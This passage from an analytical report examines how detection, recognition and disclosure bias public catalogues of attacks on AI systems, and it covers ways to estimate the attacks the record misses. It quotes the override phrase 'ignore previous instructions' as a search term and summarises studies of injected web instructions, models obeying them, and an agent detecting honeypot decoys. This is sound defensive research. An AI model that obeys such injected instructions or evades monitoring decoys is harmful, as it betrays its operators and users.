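Dividing the top and bottom by the total number of attacks gives

recorded share = true share × (π for the method ÷ average π over all attacks)

A method's recorded share is right only if π, the probability that an attack using it becomes public, equals the average across all attacks. All the shares are right only if π is the same for every method. Even if π were only one in a thousand for every method, the shares would be correct on average, though a small record would vary a lot by chance. But a method that attackers use three times as often as another will rank below it if its attacks are less than a third as likely to become public.

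### An invented year of attacks

This example uses made-up numbers. In one year, attackers carry out 1,000 attacks of three kinds, and the public record includes every attack that anyone discloses.

| | Prompt injection | Evasion | Poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| True number of attacks | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| Chance of detection | 0.5 | 0.05 | 0.01 |
| Chance of recognition, once detected | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.5 |
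| Chance of disclosure, once recognised | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.2 |
| π | 0.1 | 0.005 | 0.001 |
| Expected published cases | 40 | 2 | 0.2 |
| True share | 40% | 40% | 20% |
| Share of expected published cases | 95% | 5% | 0.5% |

Prompt injection and evasion are equally common, but prompt injection appears in the record twenty times as often. Differences in detection account for a factor of ten and differences in recognition for a factor of two, while disclosure makes no difference. The ranking would therefore improve little if victims became more willing to disclose attacks.

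The chance that all 200 poisoning attacks go unpublished is (1 − 0.001)²⁰⁰, or 82 per cent. In most years, a planner would therefore find no published poisoning attacks and might reasonably conclude that nobody carries them out.

Evasion, by contrast, seems to come and go. Attackers carry out 400 evasions every year, but an average of only two are published, so about one year in seven has no published cases and about one in seven has four or more. If the average rose to four and stayed there, an analyst couldn't tell whether attackers were using evasion twice as often or operators had become twice as good at detecting it.

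Suppose the same record also includes 50 exercises that researchers published that year: 15 on prompt injection, 15 on evasion and 20 on poisoning. Poisoning's share rises from 0.5 per cent to 22 per cent, which is close to the true 20 per cent, but only by luck. If attackers gave up poisoning, its share would still be 22 per cent, because researchers supplied nearly all the poisoning cases. A catalogue with a plausible mix of attacks can therefore contain almost no information about what attackers do.

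### When a trend is sound

The formula for published cases also gives the conditions for trusting a trend. Writing each change as this year's figure divided by last year's,

change in published cases = change in exposure × change in base rate × change in π

If exposure doubles and π rises by half, published cases triple while the base rate stays the same. Before concluding that attackers have become more active against each system, an analyst has to correct for changes in exposure and π, or show that there were none. A bias that stays constant from year to year cancels out in comparisons over time, which is why Mengesha and colleagues prefer them to absolute counts.

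Their main worked example shows how misleading a raw count can be, though it involves no attackers. They estimated how many conversations Americans had with chatbots while seeking support over suicide or self-harm, and in how many of those the chatbot encouraged self-harm or failed to discourage it.

| | 2024 | 2025 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conversations seeking support (exposure) | 4 million | 12 million | × 3 |
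| Conversations with a harmful response | 2.4 million | 4 million | × 1.7 |
| Harmful share of conversations | 60% | 33% | × 0.56 |
| Matching entries in the AI Incident Database | 2 | 12 | × 6 |

By these estimates, the danger in each conversation nearly halved, but someone who relied on the database would think the chatbots had become far more dangerous. The number of entries grew 3.6 times as fast as the number of harmful conversations, so π must have risen or the database must have taken in different material, and both seem to have happened. Only six of the 12 entries for 2025 describe individual cases. Three others are reports of safety tests, and three are stories that combine many cases.

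The estimates are rough because Mengesha and colleagues applied OpenAI's figures for ChatGPT to all chatbots. When they allowed for the uncertainty, their model gave a 59 per cent probability that use had grown while harm per conversation fell, and a 32 per cent probability that the data were inconclusive.

The team could make the comparison because OpenAI had published figures on how often users raise the subject and how its models respond. Attackers publish no such figures. When the team applied the same method to cyberattacks and deepfake scams, it labelled both "unclassifiable". It could classify voice-clone fraud only by using a measure of everyone criminals might have targeted, although it would have preferred to know how many people they actually tried to deceive.

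The share of attacks on AI systems that enter the public record has probably changed a good deal, because MITRE has made it easier to submit cases and Anthropic has improved its detection of model extraction. Either change could raise the number of published cases in a given year even if attackers' behavior stayed the same.

### When no cases appear

An empty category in a catalogue is weak evidence, but it isn't worthless. How much it can support depends on π.

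Suppose attackers strike independently of one another, at an average of λ attacks a year. The average number of published cases is λπ, and the chance of a year without any is e^(−λπ). To find the largest λ that is reasonably compatible with an empty year, set that chance to 5 per cent and solve for λ:

e^(−λπ) = 0.05, so λ = ln(20) ÷ π ≈ 3 ÷ π

If the true average were above 3 ÷ π cases a year, where π is the chance that a case becomes public, at least one case would become public in more than 95 per cent of years. Statisticians call this reasoning the rule of three.

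| π | Upper limit on attacks a year after one year with no published case |
|---|---|
| 0.5 | 6 |
| 0.1 | 30 |
| 0.005 | 600 |
| 0.001 | 3,000 |

The limit is an upper bound, not an estimate of how many attacks occurred. If π is 0.001, a year with no recorded attacks is consistent with any number of attacks from zero to 3,000.

Each additional year without a recorded case lowers the upper limit on the rate of attack. ATLAS opened in June 2021, and by July 2026 it had no incident involving a backdoor in a model. If π and the rate of attack had been constant, five years without a case would divide each limit by five, to 600 backdoor attacks a year for a π of 0.001 and about one a year for a π of 0.5, a 500-fold difference. Mengesha and colleagues decline to give any estimate when the plausible range covers more than a factor of 100. By that rule, an analyst who knew only that π lay between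 0.001 and 0.5 would also have to decline.

The limit also assumes that attacks are discovered independently. One group may use the same hidden method against hundreds of victims, so that the attacks are either all discovered together or all missed. In that case the limit applies to campaigns, and the number of attacks could be much larger. For example, the only ATLAS incident of model extraction covers three laboratories' campaigns.

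### Hidden or rare

An empty category can't by itself show whether a method is hidden or rare, unless π is fairly high.

Suppose an analyst thinks attackers are as likely to be using a method 200 times a year as twice a year. A year then passes with no published case.

| π | Chance of no case if there are 200 attacks | Chance of no case if there are two | Probability afterwards that there are only two |
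|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | almost 0 | 82% | almost 100% |
| 0.01 | 14% | 98% | 88% |
| 0.001 | 82% | 99.8% | 55% |

If π is 0.1, the absence of cases almost proves that the method is rare, but if π is 0.001, it should barely change the analyst's opinion. People who argue from the absence of cases, in either direction, usually make an assumption about π without stating it.

The main argument that poisoning is rare is that it costs too much. Suppose a stolen password costs $100 and works one time in five, while a poisoning campaign costs $20,000 and works one time in ten. A successful break-in then costs an average of $500 with passwords and $200,000 with poisoning. These figures are invented, but a large gap in the same direction would keep most criminals away from poisoning, and most known attacks do use simple methods. If cost is the reason, poisoning will stay rare only while cheaper methods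 keep working.

Some attacks may go undetected because backdoors and successful evasions leave little for a victim to notice, and few organisations search for either. Some states may also be willing to pay for attacks that most criminals would find too expensive.

Some kinds of evidence would help to decide between them.

| Evidence | Favours hidden attacks if | Favours rare attacks if |
|---|---|---|
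| Searches of systems in use | A search finds attacks that nobody had reported | A search finds none, using a detector that catches most planted attacks |
| Old cases that surface through trials, leaks or defectors | Many involve the missing method | Nearly all involve methods that are already well recorded |
| Criminal markets and attackers' own messages | People buy, sell or discuss the method | People discuss only cheaper methods |
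| Bungled attempts | Some turn up | None turn up, although beginners could try the method |

By these tests, evasion is mostly hidden, because the trade in methods of bypassing face checks and the large collections of phishing pages both show far more of it than the catalogues contain.

It is harder to tell whether backdoors in model weights are rare or just undetected. The TrojAI teams' search of public models suggests they are rare, but it could have missed carefully hidden ones. The evidence is better for ordinary criminals than for states, because state operatives don't advertise in public markets and their plans seldom come out at trial.

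The absence of bungled attempts may be the most useful clue already available, because a few incompetent attackers are enough to make a popular method visible. Suppose careful poisoners have a π of 0.0005. If only they used the method, a year with no recorded cases would be compatible with up to 6,000 attacks. Now suppose careless people with a π of 0.2 carry out 5 per cent of the attacks. The average π rises to about 0.01, and the ceiling drops to about 290 attacks.

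This argument works well for methods that anyone can try, such as posting hostile text on the web, although a moderator might mistake a bungled attempt for spam. It works badly for a method that only a few skilled organisations can use, because there may be no careless attackers to reveal it.

### Skill and stealth

Skilled attackers tend to be harder to catch because many of the abilities that make an attack work also help hide it. Someone who understands a model well can change its answer with a small alteration, which is harder to find. Someone who can test an attack on a private copy of the model sends fewer failed attempts to the real one. Skilled attackers also know what defenders look for, so they can split their queries among many accounts or stop when a victim becomes suspicious.

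Recorded incidents will over-represent clumsy attackers because their attacks are more likely to be recorded. Suppose skilled and clumsy attackers each carry out 500 attacks a year, and the probability π that an attack is recorded is 0.01 for skilled attackers and 0.2 for clumsy ones. The record would then gain five skilled attacks and 100 clumsy ones. If skilled attacks succeed 80 per cent of the time and clumsy ones 20 per cent, half of all attacks succeed, but only 23 per cent of the recorded ones do. A planner who treated the recorded attacks as representative would underestimate both the attackers' ability and the chance that an attack succeeds.

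The two failed prompt injections among the ATLAS incidents fit this pattern. More skilled attackers might not have appeared in the catalogue at all.

Some capable attackers still appear in the public record, because they want attention or do so much damage that somebody investigates. A successful attack that harms customers is also more likely to become public than a failed one that harms nobody, which pushes the recorded success rate back up. Important targets often have better monitoring, so attackers skilled enough to reach them may be more likely to be detected.

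Exercises skew the record in the other direction, because researchers gain little by publishing a crude attack that everyone already knows and so tend to publish clever ones. A catalogue of incidents and exercises may therefore contain many clumsy criminals and ingenious researchers, but very few examples of what a capable and hostile organisation would do.

### Rankings in practice

Foundjem, Tidjon and colleagues (2025), in *Multi-Agent Framework for Threat Mitigation and Resilience in AI–Based Systems*, looked for the most prominent methods of attacking machine learning. They assembled 93 threats, which they call real-world attack scenarios: 26 from ATLAS, 12 from the AI Incident Database and 55 from research literature. The methods they name as dominant include gradient-based attacks, MASTERKEY (an automated way of jailbreaking chatbots) and poisoning of federated learning, in which many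 participants train one model together.

The 55 threats from the literature are techniques, not events. A language model wrote a search query that returned 4,820 articles, the team took a random sample of 300, and software built on GPT-4o extracted the techniques. The query accepted only articles that mentioned at least one attack from a list that included data poisoning, backdoor attacks and adversarial examples. It was therefore bound to find many articles that mentioned poisoning, regardless of how often attackers used it.

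The researchers' software found 254 records of attacks in the AI Incident Database. They kept the 18 that matched techniques already listed in ATLAS or ATT&CK, and were left with 12 after removing duplicates. The matching step would have excluded any attack whose techniques were on neither list, although one aim of the study was to find threats missing from ATLAS.

The team coded none of the 12 as involving poisoning. Several are not attacks on AI, including the theft of $50 million from The DAO, a cryptocurrency fund, and a bank robbery in which fraudsters used a cloned voice. Two others concern research on Tesla's driver-assistance software and appear to describe the same work by the Chinese company Tencent. Poisoning is therefore prominent in the study because of the research articles and ATLAS, most of whose cases are exercises.

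Foundjem and colleagues argue that combining several sources guards against the bias of any one of them. Combining sources widens the range of attacks in the collection, which helps someone list possible attacks. But it can't give correct proportions, because the proportions in the collection depend on how many entries the team took from each source. In this collection, 59 per cent of entries came from the literature.

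The study and its predecessor also show how a ranking can change along with the mix of sources. *Threat Assessment in Machine Learning based Systems* (Tidjon and Khomh, 2022) used 15 cases from ATLAS, 60 from the AI Incident Database and 13 from the literature. It identified convolutional networks, a design common in image recognition, as among the most targeted models. The 2025 study ranks transformers, the design behind most language models, first, with 16 appearances compared with 12 for convolutional networks.

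Attackers may well have turned to language models in the meantime, since far more people use them, but the team had also replaced most of its sources. A lead of four cases is also small, since a split at least as uneven as 16 to 12 would occur by chance more than half the time if the two designs were equally likely to appear.

Foundjem and colleagues correct for exposure in one part of their analysis. They point out that popular models attract more attacks, so they divide the number of recorded attacks on each model family by a measure of its use. They build this measure from software downloads, model downloads, downloads of ready-made packages for running the model, and academic citations.

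| Model family | Recorded attacks, 2023–2025 | Weight for use | Adjusted figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 218 | 0.92 | 237 |
| Stable Diffusion | 144 | 0.77 | 187 |
| LLaMA-2 | 89 | 0.61 | 146 |
| CLIP and OpenCLIP | 51 | 0.34 | 150 |
| LoRA-BERT variants | 37 | 0.19 | 195 |

The adjustment moves the LoRA-BERT variants, a group of small language models, from fifth place to second. It improves on raw counts, and leaving out any one of the four measures barely changed the leading models in the ranking. But the measures suit some models badly. Most people use GPT-4 through an online service, so downloads are a poor measure of its exposure. Citations partly reflect how much researchers like to study a model, which also affects how many attacks on it they publish. The biggest problem is that the adjusted figure is still the base rate multiplied by π. If outsiders can examine one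 model closely but can only send queries to another, the two will differ in π, and dividing by use won't remove the difference.

Foundjem and colleagues found attack staging more often than any other tactic. It means preparing an attack by crafting inputs or training a copy of the target, and it appears in all 14 papers they chose as a starting point for their search. Researchers describe their own preparations in detail, but victims can seldom see an attacker's preparations.

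Reports on conventional hacking, which come mostly from defenders, have the opposite gap. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top ATT&CK Techniques* (2023) compares 22 public sources of statistics on how often hackers use the techniques in MITRE's ATT&CK. Coverage was worst for the two stages before a break-in, which happen where the victim's sensors can't detect them. The sources reported only three techniques across those two stages.

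Of the 193 techniques in ATT&CK, 36 per cent did not appear in any of the sources, and only 23 per cent appeared in five or more. Cyentia's *Multi-Source Analysis of Top MITRE ATT&CK Techniques*, a summary on the company's website, calls the missing 36 per cent a "visibility gap", which suggests that hackers used the techniques and nobody saw them, but the evidence does not show that. MITRE bases ATT&CK on real-world observations, so somebody has presumably used each technique at some time, but hackers may have rarely used many of them in the period the sources covered.

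In the full study, Cyentia is more careful about sub-techniques, the more specific versions of each technique. It found that 85 per cent of them appeared in none of the 22 sources, and acknowledges that they may have gone unobserved, unreported or both. Nine of the sources didn't report sub-techniques at all, so some of the gap comes from the format of the reports rather than from what hackers did or defenders saw.

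The sources also differed on which techniques were most common. Cyentia sorted nearly all the sources into four groups: companies that run security for others, companies that investigate break-ins, automated sensors, and open sources such as news reports. It counted 36 different techniques across the four groups' top-ten lists, which would have contained only ten if the lists had been identical.

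Only investigators listed infection through a visit to a website among their ten most widely reported techniques, probably because tracing the infection back to the site takes an investigation. One source found that hackers had encrypted the victim's data in 100 per cent of cases, because it studied only ransomware, which works by encrypting data.

The open-source group has the most in common with the public record of attacks on AI, which also depends heavily on news and voluntary disclosures. Nine of the group's ten most frequent techniques were missing from every other group's top ten. Cyentia, which had contributed one of the open sources, suspected that public accounts contain too little technical detail. A journalist may learn only how an attack ended, while an investigator with access to the victim's computers can reconstruct most of it.

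Cyentia produced a single ranking by converting each source's figures to ranks and averaging them. This was reasonable because the sources measured different things, such as the share of cases and the share of alerts. Cyentia also dropped every technique that only one source had reported, which removes some errors but may also remove techniques that are common and hard to see. Averaging can reduce the effect of individual sources' peculiarities, but it can't restore an attack that all of them missed.

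The choice of what to count also affects rankings. More sources reported the use of valid accounts, typically with stolen passwords, than any other technique. But when Cyentia ranked techniques by how often hackers used them, the use of valid accounts was not in the top ten.

Conventional security has had many years to develop sensors, and a large industry publishes what these sensors detect. Few organisations have comparable tools for monitoring their AI models, so rankings of attacks on AI are probably less reliable than Cyentia's. Users with unusual systems have even less evidence to rely on. Only one of the 22 sources reported techniques against industrial control systems, none covered mobile devices, and none ranked techniques by the damage they caused.

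## Ways to estimate what the record misses

An analyst cannot determine the true number of attacks, or π, the share that become public, from published cases alone. Estimating what is missing requires a second source of information, and each possible source has its own gaps.

| Method | What goes in | What comes out | Attacks it can't see |
|---|---|---|---|
| Overlap between lists | Two or more lists of cases | An estimated total | Those with no chance of reaching any list |
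| Sensor data | Alerts from security tools | How often tools detected each technique | Those that no tool looks for |
| Web scans | Copies of web pages, known hostile phrases | A count of planted instructions | Instructions in private places or unfamiliar wording |
| Decoys | Fake services that log visitors | Attempts per exposed system | Those by attackers who spot the decoy or want a particular victim |
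| Anonymous surveys | Practitioners' answers | The share who know of an attack | Those the victims never noticed |
| Planted attacks | Known attacks that testers insert | The share that defenders find | Those unlike the planted ones |
| Searches of old data | Stored logs, and signs of attack learned later | Earlier attacks and their dates | Those whose traces nobody kept |
| Learning from confirmed cases | Confirmed attacks and unsorted cases | A probability for each unsorted case | Those unlike any confirmed attack |

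### Overlap between catalogues

Biologists estimate how many fish live in a lake by catching some, marking and releasing them, and counting how many in a second catch have marks. This method, called capture–recapture, also works for lists of events.

Suppose one catalogue has 40 attacks, another has 30, and 12 are in both. The first catalogue then contains 12 of the second's 30 cases, or 40 per cent. If the second is a fair sample of all attacks, the first contains about 40 per cent of those too, so its 40 cases imply a total of 100. In general,

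N = n₁ × n₂ ÷ m

where n₁ and n₂ are the sizes of the lists and m is the number of cases they share. The two lists hold 58 different attacks, so about 42 are missing from both. Chance alone makes this estimate uncertain, and a 95 per cent interval runs from roughly 65 to 130.

The formula assumes that an attack on one list is no more likely than any other to be on the second. Catalogues that rely on the same news break this assumption. Mengesha and colleagues think that the AI Incident Database and the OECD's monitor probably have many sources in common. If common sources raised the number of shared cases from 12 to 24, the formula would give a total of 50. The lists would already contain 46 different attacks, so an analyst would conclude that only four were missing. Copying between catalogues has the same effect. ATLAS and AVID both include the Shanghai tax fraud, and both misreport the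 $77 million on the invoices, which suggests that their entries aren't independent.

Catalogues with different specialities cause the opposite error, an overestimate. If one collects technical attacks and the other harm to consumers, they may share only three cases, and the estimate rises to 400. The estimate also rises if the analyst fails to match some of the shared cases, which is a risk because the OECD's software can split one event into several entries and MITRE can put several campaigns into one.

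Differences in visibility can also make the estimate too low. Suppose there are 100 noisy attacks, each with a 50 per cent chance of appearing on each list, and 100 quiet ones with a 5 per cent chance. Each list would contain about 55 attacks, about 25 of them shared, and the formula would give about 120 attacks instead of 200. If the quiet attacks had no chance of reaching either list, as with backdoors that nobody has found, the formula would give 100, with no sign that another 100 existed.

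With three or more lists, analysts can model how the lists in each pair depend on each other. However, models that fit the known overlaps equally well can give very different estimates of the number of events on no list. Small overlaps also make the estimates unstable. If a list of 30 cases shared three with the 18 incidents in ATLAS, the estimated total would be 180, but one match more or fewer would change it to 135 or 270. For attacks on AI, a capture–recapture estimate is best treated as a rough minimum, and the method needs lists from different kinds of sources, such as insurance claims and AI providers' logs.

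### Sensor data

Narrative reports cover only attacks that someone thought were worth writing about, but security tools keep logging a technique however common it becomes. The Center for Threat-Informed Defense's *Sightings Ecosystem* uses such logs to measure conventional hacking. Organisations volunteer records of techniques they have detected, which the centre anonymises and combines. One round covered 26 months and more than a million events. The centre's partners included Fortinet, HCA Healthcare, JPMorgan Chase and Verizon Business.

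This approach avoids much of the bias towards novel attacks, and contributors don't have to admit publicly that anyone attacked them. But the Center for Threat-Informed Defense lists several problems with the data. Software generates most of the events, and nobody checks them by hand. Two analysts can label the same event differently. For example, if an attacker uses a valid account to run a PowerShell script, one may record the script and the other the account. Contributors can leave out details such as the region. Changes to ATT&CK also affect the results. "Timestomp" (altering a file's dates) was among the 15 most common techniques until MITRE merged it into a broader one.

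The data covers only detected events, which is its most important limitation. The centre warns that a change over time may reflect defenders getting better at detecting a technique rather than attackers using it more.

A similar scheme for attacks on AI would need tools that can detect them. Filters that look for hostile instructions could supply data on prompt injection, and providers' account monitoring could supply data on model extraction. Evasion is much harder to detect, because a tool that could reliably spot a disguised vehicle would be a better recognition model, and the operator would use it as one. Sensor data would therefore add the most for attacks that people can already detect fairly well.

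### Searching the web for hidden instructions

Researchers can search for prompt injections without waiting for victims to report them. For *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild* (2026), Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues searched 1.2 billion web addresses, about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 collection, for 3,963 phrases such as "ignore previous instructions". They added results from Censys and Shodan, two search engines for internet-connected machines. Of the 31,206 matches, they kept 15,387 after discarding others, such as tutorials and news articles that only discussed prompt injection. In Common Crawl, about one page in 124,000 contained an injection.

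| Apparent purpose | Injections | Hosts (sites or servers) |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the AI system, mostly by making it produce rubbish | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Protecting personal data or copyright | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Identifying visitors that are AI systems | 3,096 | 245 |
| Unclear | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a product, person or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Stealing data | 13 | 10 |

The rows add up to more than 15,387 because an injection can have several purposes. Many of these injections would not count as incidents under a strict definition. Site operators had put 78 per cent of the injections in their own sites' content, often to deter companies from copying it. A site operator who tells a scraper to output random numbers is interfering with an AI system but is not a typical adversary.

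The total also depends on what is counted. The 15,387 injections were on 11,722 pages and 2,042 hosts, and 54 templates accounted for 95 per cent of the injections. One template appeared 550 times on a single host, while another appeared about once on each of more than 1,000 hosts.

Khodayari and colleagues found that 99 per cent of the injections were attempts to override the model's task, largely because many of the phrases they searched for were commands to ignore earlier instructions. An injection that described one supplier as the most reliable would not have matched. Khodayari and colleagues describe their figures as a lower bound and note that the search could miss disguised wording, languages other than English, text inside images, and pages that show the instructions only to AI agents.

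Google searched the same archive, whose monthly collections contain 2 to 3 billion pages each. It looked for common phrases, used its model Gemini to judge the intent of each match, and had people check the results. Most injections were pranks, guidance for AI summaries, or attempts to promote a business or keep AI agents away. The few that tried to steal data seemed to be experiments.

Google repeated the search on several collections and found that malicious injections rose by 32 per cent between November 2025 and February 2026. Because the method was the same each time, this is better evidence of a trend than a rising number of catalogue entries. But Google published the percentage without the counts, and some of the rise could reflect a larger collection.

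Reports of selected cases give a different impression. Researchers at the security company Forcepoint found ten injections meant for purposes such as committing financial fraud, destroying data and stealing access keys, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Researchers Uncover 10 In-the-Wild Prompt Injection Payloads Targeting AI Agents*. These examples can all be genuine and still be unrepresentative. Case reports can also reveal methods that a phrase search would miss. For example, Unit 42, the research team at Palo Alto Networks, found its first case of an attempt to get past an AI system that reviews advertisements.

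The two large searches suggest that data theft through prompt injection is rare on the open web, although researchers often demonstrate it. The searches provide no evidence about attacks through private documents or email, which the exercise against Microsoft 365 Copilot used. They also don't show how many AI systems read the injected instructions and obeyed them.

### Decoys that log attackers

A decoy, or honeypot, is a fake service with no real users, so any contact with it is at least suspicious. Researchers also know the exposure (how many decoys they ran and for how long), which catalogues don't record.

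In *OllamaDrama*, Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) set up four decoys that imitated Ollama, a program for running language models on one's own machine that requires no password by default. The decoys, two on a commercial cloud and two on a university network, received 290,887 requests from 2,793 internet addresses in 84 days between June and September 2026. They report that an earlier project, HIVE-AI, had logged 16,682 requests from 1,229 addresses in 20 days.

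Nearly 80 per cent of the requests to the Ollama decoys were only for information about the server and its models. Others were attempts to read password files, run cryptocurrency-mining software, or alter a model so that it sent users requests for Bitcoin. One address sent 63,690 requests to a single decoy, more than a fifth of the total, so the number of requests is a poor measure of the number of attackers.

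The data can give a rough base rate. Forty-five addresses tried to make a decoy download a model. Counting an address once for each decoy it tried gives 83 attempts. The four decoys ran for 84 days, or 336 decoy-days in total, so a decoy received about one attempt every four days on average. The cloud decoys received 61 attempts and the university ones 22, so the rate depends heavily on where a server is.

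The overlap formula can also estimate how many addresses the decoys missed. Two of the four gave only fixed replies, and 1,799 addresses contacted at least one of these. The other two gave more flexible replies and attracted 1,859 addresses. Since there were 2,793 addresses in total, 865 must have contacted both types, which gives

1,799 × 1,859 ÷ 865 ≈ 3,870

By this estimate, about 1,100 addresses were making similar searches but never reached a decoy. The true figure is probably higher, because large scanning operations tend to contact everything, which inflates the overlap. But this isn't a count of attackers, since one person can use many addresses and some addresses belong to legitimate research projects.

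Careful attackers may recognise a decoy and leave. In *InferD*, Hammouchi and Lenzini (2026) describe decoys that answer every request from a stock of prepared replies and never run a model. These are safe and cheap, but a question that requires reasoning exposes them. Hammouchi and Lenzini expect only a small minority of visitors to ask one. However, arithmetic questions, such as seven times eight, made up 57 per cent of the prompts that Elzer and colleagues received, which suggests that checking for a working model is routine. A few addresses may have sent most of these questions, and a decoy can easily calculate the answers, as Elzer and colleagues' more flexible decoys did.

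AI agents that carry out attacks can also look for decoys. *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites an agent that identified open-source decoys 97 per cent of the time when its prompt listed signs to look for, and 19 per cent of the time without the list.

Decoys provide little evidence about the other classes of attack. The decoys used by Elzer and colleagues could not detect data poisoning, because they had no model to train, and they recorded no instructions hidden in outside documents. An attacker attempting evasion needs a real model whose decisions matter, so a state that wants to deceive a particular army's sensors has no reason to contact a decoy server.

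### Asking practitioners anonymously

Surveys can reach victims who would never make an attack public. They work best when victims know what happened to them. Mengesha and colleagues cite American surveys from 2005 to 2017 in which only about 4.8 per cent of consumer fraud victims had complained to a government body or a Better Business Bureau, a private organisation that handles complaints. The FBI received about 42,000 complaints in 2024 about a type of cryptocurrency investment fraud. If the same share of these victims complained, there were about 20 times as many victims as complaints, or roughly 850,000. The surveys supply the disclosure part of π. The estimate is uncertain because the surveys were old and covered fraud in general.

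Victims of attacks on AI often don't know what happened, so a survey measures their beliefs. Suppose 3 per cent of organisations have suffered an evasion attack and one in five of these knows it. Suppose also that 2 per cent of the rest have mistaken an ordinary error for an attack. The share who report an attack is then

0.03 × 0.2 + 0.97 × 0.02 ≈ 0.025

The survey result of 2.5 per cent is close to the true share of 3 per cent, but three-quarters of the organisations that answered "yes" are wrong. If the true share doubled to 6 per cent, the survey result would rise only to 3.1 per cent.

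The wording of the question matters at least as much. Asking about "attacks" encourages people to count every suspicious prompt, which may be why 99 per cent of organisations in the Palo Alto Networks survey reported one. It would be more useful to ask what the system did, how staff established the cause, and what evidence they kept. Sampling also needs care, because victims may be keener than others to answer, or their lawyers may forbid it.

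Anonymity may not be enough for someone bound by secrecy, but a survey can add protection by making some answers random. Each person tosses a coin in private, answers "yes" if it lands heads, and tells the truth if it lands tails. Nobody can tell whether a single "yes" came from the coin, but if 52 per cent of people say "yes", the true share is about 4 per cent. This protection makes the estimate much less precise. With 1,000 respondents, the margin of error on that 4 per cent is about six percentage points either way, so the survey couldn't distinguish a rare attack from one that never happens.

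### Planting known attacks

Testers can measure the detection rate directly by planting attacks without telling the defenders. If defenders find 10 of 50 planted attacks, they detect about 20 per cent of attacks of that kind. If they also found four real ones over the same period, the best estimate of the real total is 4 ÷ 0.2 = 20. Fifty attacks is a small test, so the detection rate could reasonably be anywhere from 11 to 33 per cent, and the real total anywhere from about 12 to 36.

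Testing the detection rate is particularly useful when defenders have found no real attacks. If they detect 20 per cent of attacks, the rule of three sets an upper limit of 3 ÷ 0.2 = 15 real attacks over the period. Without a test, an analyst has no good way to set a limit.

The TrojAI competitions did this for backdoors. A different kind of experiment provides similar evidence for prompt injection. Khodayari and colleagues took 100 of the injections they had found on the web and gave the pages containing them to 13 language models to summarise. Each model received each page in four formats, for a total of 5,200 trials. The models mentioned the injection in 16 per cent of trials overall, 25 per cent for closed commercial models and 5 per cent for small open ones.

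The models followed the injected instruction in 81 trials and mentioned that something was wrong in only six of them. An operator who relied on the models' warnings would have learned of about 7 per cent of the successful attacks. Nobody had asked the models to look for injections, and a dedicated filter might well do better. But the results suggest that a detection rate for all attempts can greatly overstate the rate for successful ones.

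Planted attacks could be especially valuable for studying evasion, because the testers know what the model should have detected. An army can disguise its own vehicle, drive it past its own sensor, and measure how often the model misses it. It can also check whether anyone notices the misses, and whether the analysts who investigate suspect a disguise or attribute the misses to the weather.

The test measures detection and perhaps recognition, but not disclosure or capture. It also doesn't show whether a real attacker has tried the same disguise. Its main weakness is that testers can plant only attacks they have thought of. If the planted attacks are cruder than the real ones, the detection rate will be too high and the estimated number of real attacks too low. Defenders who know a test is under way may also look harder than usual.

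### Searching old data

Investigators can recognise some attacks only after they learn what to look for. In software security, a zero-day attack exploits a flaw before the public knows about it. In *Before We Knew It* (2012), Leyla Bilge and Tudor Dumitraş identified malicious files that exploited flaws that had since become public, then searched old records from 11 million computers for each file's first appearance. They found that attackers had exploited 18 of the flaws before disclosure, including 11 not previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks had lasted 312 days on average.

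Zero-day attacks on those 11 flaws had gone unrecorded because of poor visibility. The method could also miss attacks, because it needed a recognisable file on a computer that the security company Symantec monitored.

Operators of AI systems could do something similar if they had kept the right data. A company that discovered a hostile email could search old mailboxes for the same text. If researchers recovered a backdoor's trigger, a provider could search past requests for it. Searching for old evasions is harder because each altered input may be unique. An operator could run stored images through a newer model and examine those where its output differed from the original model's. This would find past errors, but someone would still have to work out which were attacks.

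Hammouchi and Lenzini designed their decoys to keep data for later searches. The software saves any request with suspicious features, such as embedded code, even if it matches no known attack. This let them preserve and later analyse a program for stealing cloud passwords that matched no single known flaw when it arrived.

Many operators may not keep enough of their systems' inputs to find past attacks. Sensor images take up a lot of storage, and privacy rules encourage companies to delete conversations. Article 19 of the EU AI Act will require providers of high-risk systems to keep automatic logs for at least six months, but these logs record events and need not include every input. The six-month minimum is also much shorter than the 312 days that zero-day attacks lasted on average.

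Public archives can show that some attacks began before they were discovered. Khodayari and colleagues looked up older copies of the pages on which they had found injections. Of the 8,620 pages with a copy from a year earlier, 66 per cent already contained an injection. A catalogue that dated these injections by discovery would have placed them all in October 2025.

A search on a single day is far more likely to find a long-lived injection than a brief one, so the result doesn't mean that most injections last a year. If attackers posted equal numbers of one-day and one-year injections, the search would find about 365 of the one-year injections for each one-day injection. When the team returned to the live pages in January 2026, it could no longer find 34 per cent of the injections in the pages' main content. Some sites may have hidden them from the team's automated browser. But if most of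 the missing injections were really gone, short-lived injections must be common, and a monthly scan would miss many of them.

### Learning from confirmed cases

A large collection of failures may contain a few confirmed attacks and thousands of cases that nobody has sorted. Methods for learning from positive and unlabelled data treat the unsorted cases as unknown, because labelling them all as ordinary errors would teach a model to overlook the same kinds of attack that investigators overlooked.

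Charles Elkan and Keith Noto set out a simple version in *Learning Classifiers from Only Positive and Unlabeled Data* (2008). First, a model learns to estimate the chance that a case has the label "attack". Let c be the share of true attacks that have the label. If the labelled attacks are a random sample of all attacks, then

chance that a case is an attack = chance that it has the label ÷ c

To estimate c, the analyst sets aside some labelled attacks during training and averages the model's scores for them. Suppose a collection of 10,000 failures has 100 labelled attacks, and the average score is 0.2. Then c is about 0.2, and the collection contains about 100 ÷ 0.2 = 500 attacks, 400 of them unlabelled.

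The public record violates both assumptions behind this estimate. Labelled attacks are not a random sample, because people recognise prompt injection far more easily than evasion. A model that learned mainly from prompt injections would give a disguised vehicle a score near zero, and the estimate would leave out most evasions. The second assumption is that a case's description is enough to tell an attack from an error. If the two look alike, known attacks will score low, and the method will underestimate c and overestimate the number of attacks.

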